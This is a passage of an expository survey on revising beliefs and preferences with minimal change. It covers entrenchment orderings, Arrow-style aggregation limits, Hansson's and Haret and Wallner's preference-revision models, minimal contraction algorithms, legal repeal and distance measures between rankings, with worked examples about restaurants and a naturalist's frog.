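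This seems sensible. She was sure that if the buses were running, the bakery was open, but only because she was sure that the bakery was open. She also believed that if the bakery was closed, the buses were running, which is false only in possibility 4. The two conditionals cannot both be true if the bakery is closed, and she drops the less entrenched one.

Rott shows that a pair like this exists in any revision that is not amnesic, provided the news is consistent and contradicts a belief that is not among the agent's least entrenched. The two beliefs in such a pair are never jointly equivalent to the denial of the news. Rott blames the slogan rather than the theory, and allows that there may be a better slogan that takes all the agent's beliefs into account. Still, even an agent with a complete ordering cannot always settle a conflict by checking which of two commitments is more entrenched.

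### What people give up

Gärdenfors's proposal is about how people should revise their beliefs. In *Belief Change as Propositional Update*, Elio and Pelletier tested whether students at the University of Alberta do protect general rules when revising theirs. In one problem, students read that if an ancient ruin has a protective force field, aliens called Pylons inhabit it. They also read that no Pylons inhabit the tallest ruin, and that it therefore has no force field. They then learned that it does have one. Each student chose a new set of beliefs from a short list, and every option included this new fact.

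In the first experiment, 120 students each solved two problems, one like this and one in which the inference ran from the "if" part of the rule to the "then" part. Half the students saw nonsense syllables in place of the stories. Students kept the rule and reversed the particular fact in only 22.2% of their choices. They dropped the rule alone in 37.9%, and dropped the rule and became unsure of the fact in 39.9%. In a second experiment, 43 students chose among five options, and they kept the rule and reversed the fact in about 25% of their choices. In the third, 35 students read everyday stories, such as one about the admission rules of a photography club. On the simpler type of problem, they rejected the rule in 82% of their choices. It made no difference whether the rule was about one individual or everyone of a certain kind.

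The first two results are weaker than they look, because students choosing at random would have kept the rule 33% of the time in the first experiment and reversed only the fact 20% of the time in the second. The third result is much stronger, because there were only two options. None of the experiments is evidence that people protect a sentence because it has the form "if *p*, then *q*", as some methods for repairing databases do. The results are less of a problem for Gärdenfors, since a rule about Pylons that someone read a minute ago explains nothing and has never been useful. Elio and Pelletier note that being told to accept a sentence is not quite the same as believing it. They also describe a respectable argument for the students' choices, which is that we can be surest of observations, and rules are only hypotheses that summarise them.

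In another problem in the third experiment, students accepted *c*, "if *c*, then *h*" and "if *h*, then *m*", and then learned that *h* was false. Nothing contradicted *m*, but in 81% of their choices the students became uncertain about it. Elio and Pelletier suggest that people may pay more attention to how beliefs depend on one another than to how many they change. In two further experiments, students' choices did not match any of four formal definitions of minimal change.

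### What could make a value entrenched

Dependence could also matter for values, and so could several other things. Suppose the woman who preferred the hills to the sea and the sea to the city also ranks the lakes between the hills and the sea. When she comes to prefer the city to the hills, she has to give up at least one of three preferences: hills over lakes, lakes over sea, or sea over city. Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, show that a ranking of such comparisons can guide the choice, but she still needs some basis for the ranking. When she thinks about her three preferences, she finds the following:

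| | Hills over lakes | Lakes over sea | Sea over city |
|---|---|---|---|
| How strong is it? | Moderate | Slight | Very strong |
| Does she hold it for its own sake? | Yes | No, the lakes are on the railway | No, she goes there to surf |
| What other preferences rest on it? | None | Several, such as wanting a flat near the station and a railcard instead of a car | One, wanting to keep her surfboard |
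| How old is it? | She has had it since childhood | Ten years | One year |
| Does she endorse it on reflection? | No, she thinks it is snobbery she learned from her father | Yes, because she would rather not drive | She has no objection |

Each preference comes first by at least one criterion and last by another. Going by the majority of criteria does not help either, because her ranking of her preferences is then a cycle too. Sea over city beats hills over lakes on strength, dependants and reflection. Hills over lakes beats lakes over sea on strength, age and being held for its own sake. Lakes over sea beats sea over city on dependants, age and reflection.

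### Doyle's aggregation result

Doyle raises the same difficulty for beliefs. An agent might prefer one belief to another because it is more specific, more probable or from a better authority, and could count either recent adoption or long standing in its favour. Each criterion is *partial*, meaning that it may not rank every pair, and different criteria can conflict. Doyle asks whether an agent could combine any such criteria into one overall ranking that met five conditions:

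- *Collective rationality*: whatever the partial rankings are, the method turns them into a single transitive ranking.
- *Unanimity*: if some criterion ranks X above Y and none ranks Y above X, X comes above Y overall.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the overall ranking of X and Y depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- *Nondictatorship*: no single criterion always gets its way.
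- *Conflict resolution*: if any criterion compares X and Y, the overall ranking compares them as well.

No method meets all five conditions when there are more than two alternatives. Doyle and Michael Wellman had proved this by extending Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining the preferences of individuals into those of a group. The theorem doesn't depend on the alternatives being belief states, so it applies equally to someone ranking her preferences, or whole ways of revising them. Majority rule failed the woman because it does not always produce a transitive ranking.

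She can still choose which condition to give up. She could rank her criteria, using strength first, then reflection to break ties, and so on. Doyle calls such rules *lexicographic*, because they work like alphabetical order, and objects that they make the first criterion a dictator and need constant adjustment by hand. They can also be crude. Under a related rule, an agent ranks sets of beliefs by the most valuable belief in each, so she will discard a thousand good beliefs to save one that is barely better than any of them.

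Doyle also considers limiting the kinds of ranking the method must handle, but leaves open whether such limits are reasonable outside the study of knowledge. The conditions assume that the method uses only rankings. If the woman could say how much strength a given number of years of standing was worth, she could add everything up, but she would then have to choose that rate.

Perhaps the least bad option is to give up conflict resolution and leave some pairs unranked. She would then often have more than one acceptable revision, which does not seem irrational. However, Gärdenfors's postulates require every pair to be comparable, so she would no longer have an entrenchment ordering in his sense.

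### Testing the postulates on values

The entrenchment postulates may not suit values. One of them, dominance, relies on implication, and it is not obvious that wanting one thing ever implies wanting another. Several other relations between values could take the place of implication.

One is transitivity. Alechina, Liu and Logan, in *Efficient minimal preference change*, treat a set of preferences as a special kind of theory. If transitivity takes the place of logic, preferring hills to lakes and lakes to the sea implies preferring hills to the sea. Conjunctiveness makes the pair at least as entrenched as its weaker member, and Dominance makes the implied preference at least as entrenched as the pair. So the woman would have to hold her preference for hills over the sea at least as firmly as the weaker of the other two. This works well if entrenchment is strength of preference, since the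 gap between the hills and the sea is at least as large as either of the smaller gaps. It works less well if entrenchment comes from reflection, because someone might approve of each of a series of small preferences for comfort over exercise and be appalled by the large one they add up to.

Another candidate for implication between values is the relation between ends and means. The naturalist wanted her frog to survive, so she wanted to fence the pond. If this were implication, Dominance would make her desire for the fence at least as entrenched as her desire for the frog's survival. But she gave up the fence as soon as she heard about the fungus, without caring any less about the frog. Her desire for the fence followed from her end only together with a belief about herons. One could add that belief to the premises, and Dominance would then require only that her desire for the fence be at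 least as entrenched as the less entrenched of her end and her belief. This is reasonable, but a single ordering then has to rank values against beliefs.

Conjunctiveness is easy to misapply. If the naturalist separately values the survival of the pond species and the survival of the common one, she cannot stop holding both values without giving up at least one. But she might instead have a single value, that both species survive, and be indifferent to the survival of either one alone, as in the first of the four repairs considered earlier. She could then give up that value without losing a separate value for either species, because she has none.

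Maximality is even more doubtful. It entails that no value is as entrenched as a truth of logic, so for any value, there is something the agent would sooner keep. Many parents would deny that this is true of their children's welfare. The encyclopedia reports a similar worry about beliefs, that an agent may refuse to give up some sentences that are not truths of logic.

One version of the theory does without Dominance. Doyle describes how Bernhard Nebel ranked only an agent's basic beliefs, in any order, regardless of which implied which, and still obtained contractions that satisfied all the AGM postulates. Similarly, the naturalist could rank only her ends and work out the means as she went along. This suits the frog and the fence, but she would need to know which of her values were basic. As with belief bases, two people with the same preferences could then revise them differently.

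### A regress

An agent can judge which of her beliefs are most useful by appealing to her goals, which need not change when her beliefs do. It is harder to see what she can appeal to when she is revising the goals themselves. To rank her preferences by how much they are worth keeping, she has to make a value judgement, which might need revision too. The woman endorsed lakes over sea because she would rather not drive. If she came to doubt her preference for not driving, she would need a further value to decide whether to keep it, and the same question would arise about that value.

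She could try to stop the regress with facts about her preferences, such as how long she has had each one or how hard it would be to lose. These facts could predict which preferences she will give up, but not which she should. Someone trying to break a habit, for example, may see its strength as a reason to try harder. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, notes that people often read formal models of preference revision as advice. An ordering based on how old preferences are or how hard they would be to lose would need further support before anyone should take it as advice.

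She could also look for a ranking that she would still accept after applying it to itself. This is a reasonable test, but too many rankings could pass it. Someone who had always deferred to her oldest preferences could defend that policy because it is old, and someone who felt strongly that the strongest preferences should win could defend that policy because she felt strongly about it.

People can still revise their values sensibly despite the regress, because they rarely doubt all of them at once and can hold some fixed while they reconsider others. But the result then depends on which values they hold fixed.

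### Preferences as fixed reference points

Two papers from Lingnan University in Hong Kong make this dependence explicit. *Preference revision and Bayesian updating* (2026) develops a theory of minimal change in which the agent trusts some of her preferences more than others and treats the trusted ones as reference points. It examines what happens to her other preferences when she learns that an event has occurred.

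The naturalist's choice between the fence and the boots can show how this works. Suppose she reached her original estimates of the frog's chances as follows:

| | If herons are the main threat (probability ¾) | If the fungus is the main threat (probability ¼) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence the pond | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Make visitors wash their boots | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

She prefers the fence overall, but she also has a *conditional preference* for the boots, given that the fungus is the main threat. When she learns that it is, she can no longer keep both preferences unchanged. If she trusts the conditional preference, she switches to the boots.

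The paper's main result generalizes this and also uses preferences over *constant acts*, which have the same outcome whatever the facts are. An act that guaranteed the frog's survival would be constant, so preferring it to one that guaranteed extinction reflects the naturalist's values, not her beliefs. If an agent takes both her conditional preferences and her preferences over constant acts as reference points, there is exactly one admissible way to revise the rest. It gives the same preferences as Bayesian conditioning, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. In the doctoral thesis *Preference Bayesianism*, Wang (2024) likewise derives Bayes' rule as a special case of changing one's preferences as little as possible.

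The result changes with the reference point. If the naturalist trusted her overall preference for the fence more than her conditional preference for the boots, she would still prefer the fence after hearing about the fungus. She would have to reverse the conditional preference instead, as if a fence protected better against a fungus than boots do. This looks perverse, but minimal change alone does not rule it out, because the reversal keeps the preference she trusted most.

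The second paper, *Bayesian update rules and minimal-change preference revision* (2026), considers agents whose beliefs are too vague for single probabilities. A set of probability functions can represent such an agent, and the orthodox rule is to condition each function in the set separately. The paper finds that this rule can force the agent to abandon preferences that a minimal change could have kept.

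A well-known case of this kind is *dilation*, in which evidence makes a precise probability vague. Suppose someone is about to see the result of a fair coin toss, and has no idea whether a sealed envelope contains the word "yes". A reliable friend tells her that the coin landed heads if and only if the envelope says "yes". If she had treated the coin and the envelope as independent, the orthodox rule makes her as vague about the coin as she was about the envelope. According to *Bayesian update rules and minimal-change preference revision*, she can block dilation by keeping the relevant judgements of likelihood among her reference points. But if she keeps her judgement that heads and tails are equally likely, for example, she has to give "yes" a probability of one half, although she seems to have learned nothing about the envelope that would justify it. The paper argues that vagueness can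 have different sources, which can justify different responses to the same news.

Coussement, de Cooman and De Vos (2025), in *Conditioning Accept-Desirability models in the context of AGM-like belief change*, also express learning in terms of preference. In their account, observing an event introduces new indifferences between options. For instance, once the naturalist knows that the fungus is the threat, she can be indifferent between two plans that differ only in how they deal with herons.

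The reference-point theory specifies what an agent must hold fixed for Bayesian conditioning to count as the smallest change, but she must still decide which preferences to trust. The result about conditioning also keeps her values fixed, since it takes her preferences over constant acts as given. This causes no trouble when the naturalist learns about the fungus. But when she learns that the spotted frog is two species, an act that guarantees "the spotted frog survives" could result in the survival of both species, only the pond species or only the common one. She cannot hold her preference for that act fixed until she decides which of these outcomes her preference was for.

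## Revising a preference ordering with minimal change

The naturalist has trouble because the alternatives she has to rank have changed. Preferences can also change while the alternatives stay the same, as when someone changes her mind about two restaurants she already knows. Belief revision should be easiest to apply in such cases, and most of it does apply, although Recovery fails for the simplest way of representing preferences.

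### Comparisons in place of beliefs

To apply AGM theory to preferences, we can replace the sentences in a belief set with comparisons of the form "A is at least as good as B". Someone who accepts this comparison but not its converse strictly prefers A to B, and someone who accepts both is indifferent between them. Transitivity determines many of the comparisons that follow from those already accepted, as logic does for beliefs, and a cycle of strict preferences is the equivalent of a contradiction.

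The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed a model of this kind in 1995. As Alechina and colleagues describe it, he distinguished four kinds of change. An agent can acquire a preference (revision) or lose one (contraction) while the alternatives stay fixed, and she can also add or remove alternatives.

The denial of a belief *p* is ¬*p*, but someone who does not prefer A to B might prefer B to A, be indifferent, consider the two incomparable, or have no view. The background rules for preferences are also easier to dispute than the rules of logic. For instance, Alechina and colleagues do not require someone who is indifferent between A and B, and prefers C to B, to prefer C to A. You might like ice cream and sorbet equally, and prefer fruit salad to ice cream because it is healthier, but not know how healthy sorbet is. They also leave the rule out because they know of no efficient algorithm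 that handles it.

### The restaurant example

Grüne-Yanoff explains Hansson's model with an example about three restaurants. A diner prefers the Afghan restaurant to the Bangladeshi one and the Bangladeshi one to the Chinese one. After trying the Afghan and Chinese menus again, she prefers the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan one. Only her taste matters here, not her beliefs about the restaurants. If she wants a complete ranking without ties, she has three options.

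Hansson treats an ordering as a set of pairs, one for each comparison, and measures the distance between two orderings by their *symmetric difference*, the set of pairs in one but not the other. Each reversal counts twice because it removes one pair and adds another.

| New ordering, best first | Old preferences reversed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | Afghan over Chinese, Afghan over Bangladeshi | 4 |
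| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | Afghan over Chinese, Bangladeshi over Chinese | 4 |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | All three | 6 |

Minimal change therefore excludes the third ordering and leaves a tie between the other two.

The third ordering makes every change that the first one makes, and one more, so it is further from the old ordering however much weight we give each comparison. Minimal change therefore excludes the third ordering. It could not exclude any candidate revision for the woman who heard that the bakery was closed, since Rott proved that when news contradicts an agent's beliefs, the changes in one candidate revision never include all the changes in another.

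The difference is that Hansson's measure counts only single comparisons. If it also counted compound sentences, Rott's result would apply again. For example, the diner's old ordering made it true that "Afghan is better than Chinese, or Chinese is better than Bangladeshi", which stays true in the third ordering but becomes false in the first. Counting that in favour of the third ordering seems silly only because we already think of single comparisons as more basic than the sentences built from them.

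The exclusion also depends on requiring a complete ranking. Suppose the diner can have gaps in her preferences, and keeps only her new preference for Chinese over Afghan. She has lost three comparisons and gained one, so the distance between her old and new orderings is again 4. Amnesic revision then ties with the two sensible answers, as it did in the bakery example.

Hansson breaks ties by letting the agent give some preferences priority, so that she changes them last. She first compares the candidates by how much they change these preferences, and considers the total distance only if those changes are equal. If the diner gives priority to Afghan over Bangladeshi, she ends up with Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi. This works like an entrenchment ordering with only two levels, and the agent still has to decide which preferences go in the upper one.

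Longer lists produce more ties between minimal revisions. Grüne-Yanoff mentions a lunch place with 23 items on its menu. Suppose a customer has a strict ranking of all 23 and comes to prefer the last to the first. She must also reverse her preference between each of the 21 dishes in between and at least one of those two, so at least 22 of her 253 comparisons change. She can keep the number to 22 by cutting the list of 21 at any point, putting the dishes before the cut above the two that changed places and the rest below them. There are 22 places to cut, including the two ends, so minimal change rules out all but 22 of the possible rankings.

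Other information about the alternatives may matter more than the number of reversals. Grüne-Yanoff imagines that the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef and are therefore very similar. The diner's new preference for Chinese over Afghan then gives her a reason to prefer Chinese to Bangladeshi as well. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that the third ordering, which Hansson's measure excludes, now fits best. This does not seem right, because the second ordering already puts Chinese above both and keeps Afghan over Bangladeshi. The similarity looks like a reason to break the tie, not to make a larger change. However, Hansson's priorities cannot easily express this kind of reason, since it concerns how one preference should change if another does.

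The diner may also face fewer ties if she has fewer preferences. Suppose she prefers both Afghan and Chinese to Bangladeshi but has never compared Afghan with Chinese. She then comes to prefer Bangladeshi to Afghan. Grüne-Yanoff argues that she should reverse that one preference and leave the other alone, whereas she would face a tie if she had also preferred Afghan to Chinese. This result requires weaker background rules, which forbid cycles but do not demand transitivity. If her preferences must be transitive, she has to either start preferring Chinese to Afghan or stop preferring Chinese to Bangladeshi. Both options have a distance of 3, so they tie.

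### Haret and Wallner's two models

In *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, Haret and Wallner start from the same problem, using films on a streaming service instead of restaurants, and offer two models.

The first is based on distance. A list of comparisons represents all the complete orderings that agree with it. When the agent accepts a new list, she moves to the orderings that agree with the new list and are closest to some ordering that agreed with the old list. The usual measure is the *Kendall tau* distance, the number of pairs that two orderings rank in opposite ways. The distances for the diner's options are 2, 2 and 3.

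Haret and Wallner adapt the AGM postulates for revision to this setting. They prove that a revision method satisfies them if and only if it ranks all possible orderings by how well they fit the old preferences, with those that agree completely at the top, and then picks the highest-ranked orderings that agree with the new preference. This is Grove's construction with orderings in place of worlds, and it is just as permissive. An agent could treat all orderings that conflict with her old preferences as equally far from them. Her revisions would then satisfy every postulate but be amnesic whenever the new preference conflicted with her old ones.

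A different distance will not necessarily break the diner's tie. One of her options is to change her old ordering to Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan. If we rename the Afghan restaurant "Chinese", the Bangladeshi one "Afghan" and the Chinese one "Bangladeshi", the same change goes from her other option, Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi, to her old ordering. So if the distance does not depend on names and is the same in both directions, her two options are equally far from her old ordering. To choose between them, she needs information about the restaurants, or about her preferences beyond their order.

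The tie also makes it hard to say what she now prefers. The two closest orderings agree only that Chinese is better than Afghan. If she writes down only that, her list also allows the third ordering, which minimal change was supposed to exclude. Haret and Wallner prove that the same problem arises for any distance that meets four conditions. The distance must be symmetric, be unaffected by renaming the options, agree with Kendall tau about which of two orderings is further from a given one, and depend only on the parts of the orderings that differ. They conjecture that amnesic revision is the only method of this first kind that can always express its result as a single list.

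We could describe the diner's new state with a compound sentence: she prefers Afghan to Bangladeshi or Bangladeshi to Chinese. This is normal for beliefs, since a detective can believe that either the butler or the cook did it without believing it of either one in particular. It is less clear what it would mean for the diner to have one of two preferences if there is no fact about which one she has. She might be unsure what she prefers, but the compound sentence was supposed to describe her preferences, not her uncertainty about them.

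Haret and Wallner's second model avoids this by always producing a single complete ordering. The agent must start with a complete ordering and a strict ranking of its *adjacent* comparisons (those between neighbours on the list) by how firmly she holds them. She does not need to rank comparisons between items further apart, because they follow from the adjacent ones.

Suppose the diner also knows a Danish restaurant, which she likes least. She holds Afghan over Bangladeshi most firmly, then Bangladeshi over Chinese, then Chinese over Danish. When she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan, she proceeds as follows:

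1. She accepts the new preference, along with every old one that is not part of a cycle with it. This keeps Danish at the bottom.
2. She adds back Afghan over Bangladeshi, which causes no cycle.
3. She tries to add back Bangladeshi over Chinese. This would create a cycle, so she leaves it out.
4. She already has Chinese over Danish, so she stops.

The result is Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi, Danish.

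In a second representation theorem, which covers this model, Haret and Wallner prove that a method satisfies four postulates if and only if some ranking of the adjacent comparisons produces it. The most important postulate requires the agent to build her new ordering only from the new preference and her old ones. This excludes the diner's third option without measuring any distances, because Chinese over Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi over Afghan were not among her old preferences, and neither follows from the new one. The other three postulates deal with new preferences that form a cycle, different wordings of the same preferences, and new preferences that arrive in two parts.

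The proof also shows how to discover the ranking. We can find out whether the diner holds Afghan over Bangladeshi more firmly than Chinese over Danish by asking what she would do if she came to prefer Bangladeshi to Chinese and Danish to Afghan. She could then keep only one of her two original preferences, and the one she kept would be the firmer. As with entrenchment, this shows that an orderly reviser behaves as though she had a ranking, but it does not show where she should get one.

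### Giving up a preference

Sometimes people lose a preference without acquiring the opposite one. Mindolin and Chomicki (2009), in *Contracting preference relations for database applications*, describe a car buyer, Mary, who prefers newer cars, and cheaper ones among cars of the same year. She decides that a 2007 car costing 12,000 is not better than one costing 15,000. She cannot delete only this preference, because it follows from two others she still holds. She prefers the car at 12,000 to one at 14,000, and the one at 14,000 to the one at 15,000. One solution is to stop preferring the car at 12,000 to any 2007 car that costs up to 15,000.

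Alechina and colleagues define a minimal contraction as one that removes as few comparisons as possible. In their example, Alice prefers apples to pears, pears to oranges and oranges to bananas, along with everything that follows by transitivity. She learns how healthy bananas are and comes to prefer them to apples. Following the Levi identity, she first gives up her preference for apples over bananas and then adds the new one.

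Mindolin and Chomicki list the ways to give up the first-over-last preference in an ordering of four things without removing anything unnecessarily. For Alice's fruit, these are:

| What Alice gives up besides apples over bananas | Her ranking after she adds bananas over apples | Comparisons reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Pears over bananas, oranges over bananas | Bananas, apples, pears, oranges | 3 |
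| Apples over pears, apples over oranges | Pears, oranges, bananas, apples | 3 |
| Apples over pears, oranges over bananas | Pears, bananas, apples, oranges | 3 |
| Apples over oranges, pears over bananas, pears over oranges | Oranges, bananas, apples, pears | 4 |

In all four cases, putting back any comparison Alice gave up would either bring back apples over bananas or require her to put back another one too. So all four rows satisfy the rule "remove nothing unnecessarily", but the rule "remove as few as possible" excludes the last row. That row could still be the best choice if some preferences take priority over others. If Alice's firmest preferences are apples over pears and oranges over bananas, it is the only ranking that keeps both.

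Alechina and colleagues' algorithm finds one of the smallest contractions. To give up her preference for A over C, the agent lists every item X that she ranks below A and above C. She deletes X over C for each item, and then deletes A over C. Alice therefore drops pears over bananas and oranges over bananas, as in the first row.

No contraction can remove fewer comparisons. Each item X ranked between A and C gives a separate route from A to C, through "A over X" and "X over C", and the agent has to break every route. With *n* such items, she must remove at least *n* + 1 comparisons, including A over C, and the algorithm removes exactly that many. Transitivity cannot restore any comparison she deletes. To derive X over C again, she would need to rank some Y below X and above C, but she has also deleted Y over C for every such Y. The algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number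 of alternatives.

Giving up several preferences at once is much harder. Suppose the diner, with her original ordering, wants to give up both Afghan over Chinese and Afghan over Bangladeshi. If she uses the algorithm for the first, she also loses Bangladeshi over Chinese, and when she then gives up the second, she has no preferences left. She could have deleted only the two she wanted to give up. Alechina and colleagues prove that finding the smallest contraction in general is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. They show that any method for finding it could also be used to find the fewest links to cut in a network to separate given pairs of points, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

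Counting is more useful for these contractions than it was for belief sets. Maxichoice contraction led to an opinion about everything because belief sets contain compound sentences like "the bakery is open or it will rain". A set of comparisons contains no such sentences, so if Alice has no view about mangoes, she still has none after she changes her mind about bananas.

The smallest contraction is usually not unique, however, and the algorithm returns only one. Mindolin and Chomicki suggest showing the proposed contraction to the user, who can reject it, name preferences to protect, and try again. This is sensible for a database, because the user often knows something about their preferences that the program has no record of. It helps less when someone is still deciding which of their preferences to keep.

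### Which postulates survive

For sets of comparisons, Gärdenfors's six basic postulates for contraction fare as follows:

| Postulate | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| Closure | Yes, with transitivity and a few similar rules in place of logic |
| Success | Yes, except that everything remains as good as itself |
| Inclusion | Yes |
| Vacuity | Yes |
| Extensionality | Yes for a single comparison, but not for a set of them |
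| Recovery | No |

Alechina and colleagues show why Extensionality fails for sets. Suppose someone thinks that A, B and C are equally good. She could give up the judgements that A equals B and that A equals C and still think that B equals C, but not if she gives up all three judgements. Yet both sets of judgements have the same consequences, because B equals C follows from the other two.

The failure of Recovery is more important. The diner's original ordering is a set of three comparisons: Afghan over Bangladeshi, Bangladeshi over Chinese, and Afghan over Chinese. When she gives up Afghan over Chinese, the algorithm also removes Bangladeshi over Chinese, leaving only Afghan over Bangladeshi. Later she goes back to preferring Afghan to Chinese. She now prefers Afghan to both of the others, but this implies nothing about how they compare with each other, so Bangladeshi over Chinese does not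 return. If she had dropped Afghan over Bangladeshi instead, that would not have returned either, so no contraction of this set can satisfy both Success and Recovery.

Hansson's own model does satisfy Recovery. Mindolin and Chomicki attribute the difference to his richer language, which includes compound sentences. In his model, an agent's state can consist of several orderings, and she accepts whatever is true in all of them. To give up a preference, she adds the closest orderings in which it is false. If we leave aside ties and gaps, the diner adds the two orderings that were equally close in the restaurant example. No single comparison is true in all three of her orderings, but one conditional is: "if Afghan is better than Chinese, then Afghan is better than Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi is better than Chinese". When she goes back to preferring Afghan to Chinese, this conditional restores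 her other two preferences.

A conditional of the same form caused the trouble about Cleopatra's children, and it can have unwanted results here too. If the diner dropped her preference for Bangladeshi over Chinese food only to stay consistent, she would probably want it back, but she would not if she dropped it because she had grown tired of Bangladeshi food. Hansson's model restores the preference in both cases, and a set of comparisons does not restore it in either case, because neither approach records why she dropped it.

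The basic postulates for revision carry over more easily. In their earlier paper, Haret and Wallner use one postulate in place of Closure, Success, Inclusion and Consistency, and another in place of Vacuity. The supplementary postulates, which concern news that comes in two parts, need a restriction. Suppose the diner ranks the four restaurants as before and holds each adjacent comparison as firmly as before. If she comes to prefer Danish to Afghan, she drops Chinese over Danish, which she holds least firmly. But if she comes to prefer both Danish and Chinese to Afghan, she can no longer keep both Afghan over Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi over Chinese. She drops Bangladeshi over Chinese, and can then keep Chinese over Danish.

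This seems reasonable, but it violates Haret and Wallner's version of a supplementary postulate. The postulate lets the diner keep only preferences that follow from the result of the first revision together with the second piece of news, and the preference for Chinese over Danish does not follow. In belief revision, the second piece of news would contradict that result, and a contradiction implies every sentence, so the postulate would be satisfied trivially. Here the conflict is a cycle among Afghan, Bangladeshi and Chinese, which does not imply a preference for Chinese over Danish. Haret and Wallner therefore apply the supplementary postulates only to *coordinated* news, meaning roughly that the second part does not stop the agent from keeping combinations of old preferences that the first part allowed.

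### Changing norms

AGM theory grew partly out of work on the repeal of laws, but it has turned out to need changes to handle repeal too. In *Changing Legal Systems*, Governatori and Rotolo consider two kinds of repeal. *Annulment* cancels a rule and all its effects from the start. *Abrogation* normally removes a rule from the time of repeal onward and leaves at least some of its past effects in place. For instance, one rule might class people who earn less than 5,000 euros a year as needy, and another might give needy people the right to a free council house. If the legislature annuls the first rule a year later, people who were needy only under that rule lose their right to a house. If it abrogates the rule, they may keep the house, though they might not count as needy for new benefits.

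Governatori and Rotolo first try applying contraction to the conclusions that a code supports in a particular case. This satisfies all the AGM postulates but gets annulment wrong. If we remove the conclusion that someone is needy, the conclusion that they have a right to a house stays, because a set of conclusions does not include information about which ones depended on which. Removing everything that follows from being needy would remove too much, since the person might be entitled to a house on some other ground. The method can also change the law when only the facts have changed. Suppose the code says that people with high incomes pay the top rate of tax, and we contract by the fact that Nino has a high income. The new code then consists of one rule, which applies the top rate regardless of income.

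They then consider a method that keeps the existing rules and blocks their effects by adding exceptions. This method cannot satisfy Inclusion, the postulate that contraction adds no new beliefs. Suppose one rule allows everyone to fish in a lake, another forbids commercial operators to fish there, and a third classes Ana as a commercial operator. If neither of the first two rules has priority, a cautious judge draws no conclusion about whether Ana may fish. If the judge then gives up the conclusion that Ana is a commercial operator, the first rule leads to the new conclusion that she may fish.

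Preferences that rest on reasons could behave in the same way. Someone might like the sea for the swimming, dislike it for the crowds, and have no preference between the sea and the hills. If she stops minding crowds, she has only given up a reason, but she may gain a preference for the sea. A model that represents her preferences only as a set of comparisons cannot explain this change because it leaves out her reasons.

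Law at least has public criteria for deciding which rules to keep. Maranhão and colleagues list three: a rule from a higher authority overrides one from a lower authority, a later rule overrides an earlier one, and a specific rule overrides a general one. The first clearly takes precedence, but the other two can conflict. In their example, a new statute lets private road operators use the roadside commercially, while an older rule gives electricity companies the right to run their cables there. If the operators want to charge the electricity companies, the later rule supports the operators, but the older rule supports the electricity companies and is arguably more specific. Lawyers can also dispute which rule is more specific.

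Governatori and Rotolo conclude that neither belief revision nor the revision of belief bases can describe annulment and abrogation properly. They instead propose a model in which rules have dates and there are two timelines, one within each version of the legal system and one for how the system itself changes. Maranhão and colleagues are more favourable to AGM theory, which they think suits questions about which rules belong to a code, while methods that work directly on the rules are better for describing how a rule's effects start and stop. A corresponding approach to preferences would use minimal change to decide which basic preferences to keep, and work out the others again from the agent's reasons.

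## Measures of how far a value has changed

The size of a change in values depends on what we count. Suppose the customer with a ranking of 23 lunch dishes falls ill after eating her favourite and moves it to the bottom of her list. She has changed her mind about only one dish, but she has reversed 22 comparisons, because she now prefers every other dish to it.

### Three distances

Grüne-Yanoff compares three ways to measure how far new preferences are from old ones:

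- *Pairwise distance* is the number of reversed pairs. This is the Kendall tau distance, and half of Hansson's.
- *Reassignment distance* is the number of alternatives that have to receive a new utility to produce the new ordering, if the agent leaves as many as possible unchanged.
- *Utility distance* is the total difference between the old and new utilities after rescaling. If *u* and *w* are the two utility functions and *U* and *W* are their average values, it is the sum of |*u*(*x*)/*U* − *w*(*x*)/*W*| over all alternatives *x*.

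Statisticians also use measures closely related to the other two, and *A central limit theorem for a new statistic on permutations* (2016) lists them among the standard ways to compare rankings. Reassignment distance is the *Ulam distance*, the number of alternatives left outside the largest group whose members keep their order relative to one another. When utilities are evenly spaced, utility distance is proportional to *Spearman's footrule*, the total number of places that the alternatives move.

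Each distance suits a different view of what a value is. Pairwise distance treats a value as a collection of comparisons and ignores how strong they are. Reassignment distance treats a value as a list of scores and counts a slight change in a score the same as a large one. Grüne-Yanoff finds this measure most plausible if the mind actually stores such scores, so that revising a preference means erasing one score and writing in another. Utility distance makes sense if a value consists of degrees of desire and larger changes in degree take more effort.

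These views can give opposite answers about which of two changes is larger. A second customer swaps her first dish with her second, her third with her fourth, and so on down to the twenty-second. She reverses 11 comparisons and has to reassign 11 dishes. Her change is half as large as the first customer's by pairwise distance but eleven times as large by reassignment distance.

### Bradley's model of changing desires

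Grüne-Yanoff uses the distances to compare Hansson's model with a Bayesian one by the philosopher Richard Bradley. In *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007), Bradley represents an agent by a probability function *P* and a *desirability* function *v*, which measures how good it would be to learn that something is true. If something could come true in several ways, its desirability is the average desirability of those ways, weighted by how likely each would be if the thing were true.

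A change begins in a *partition*, a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. Suppose the agent's probabilities or desirabilities for these possibilities change. Her new desirability for any proposition *X* is then

*v*′(*X*) = Σ [*v*(*X* & *E*) + *v*′(*E*) − *v*(*E*)] × *P*′(*E* | *X*)

where the sum covers every possibility *E* in the partition, and *P*′(*E* | *X*) is the new probability of *E* given *X*. For each way that *X* could come true, the agent takes its old desirability and adds however much *E* has gained or lost. She then averages the results.

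Suppose the diner's desirabilities for the Afghan, Bangladeshi and Chinese restaurants are 3, 2 and 1. A friend suggests going to Mill Street, where they would be equally likely to end up at the Afghan or the Bangladeshi restaurant, so going there has a desirability of 2.5. If the desirabilities of the restaurants change to 2, 1 and 3, the formula gives Mill Street a new value of (3 + 2 − 3) × ½ + (2 + 1 − 2) × ½ = 1.5.

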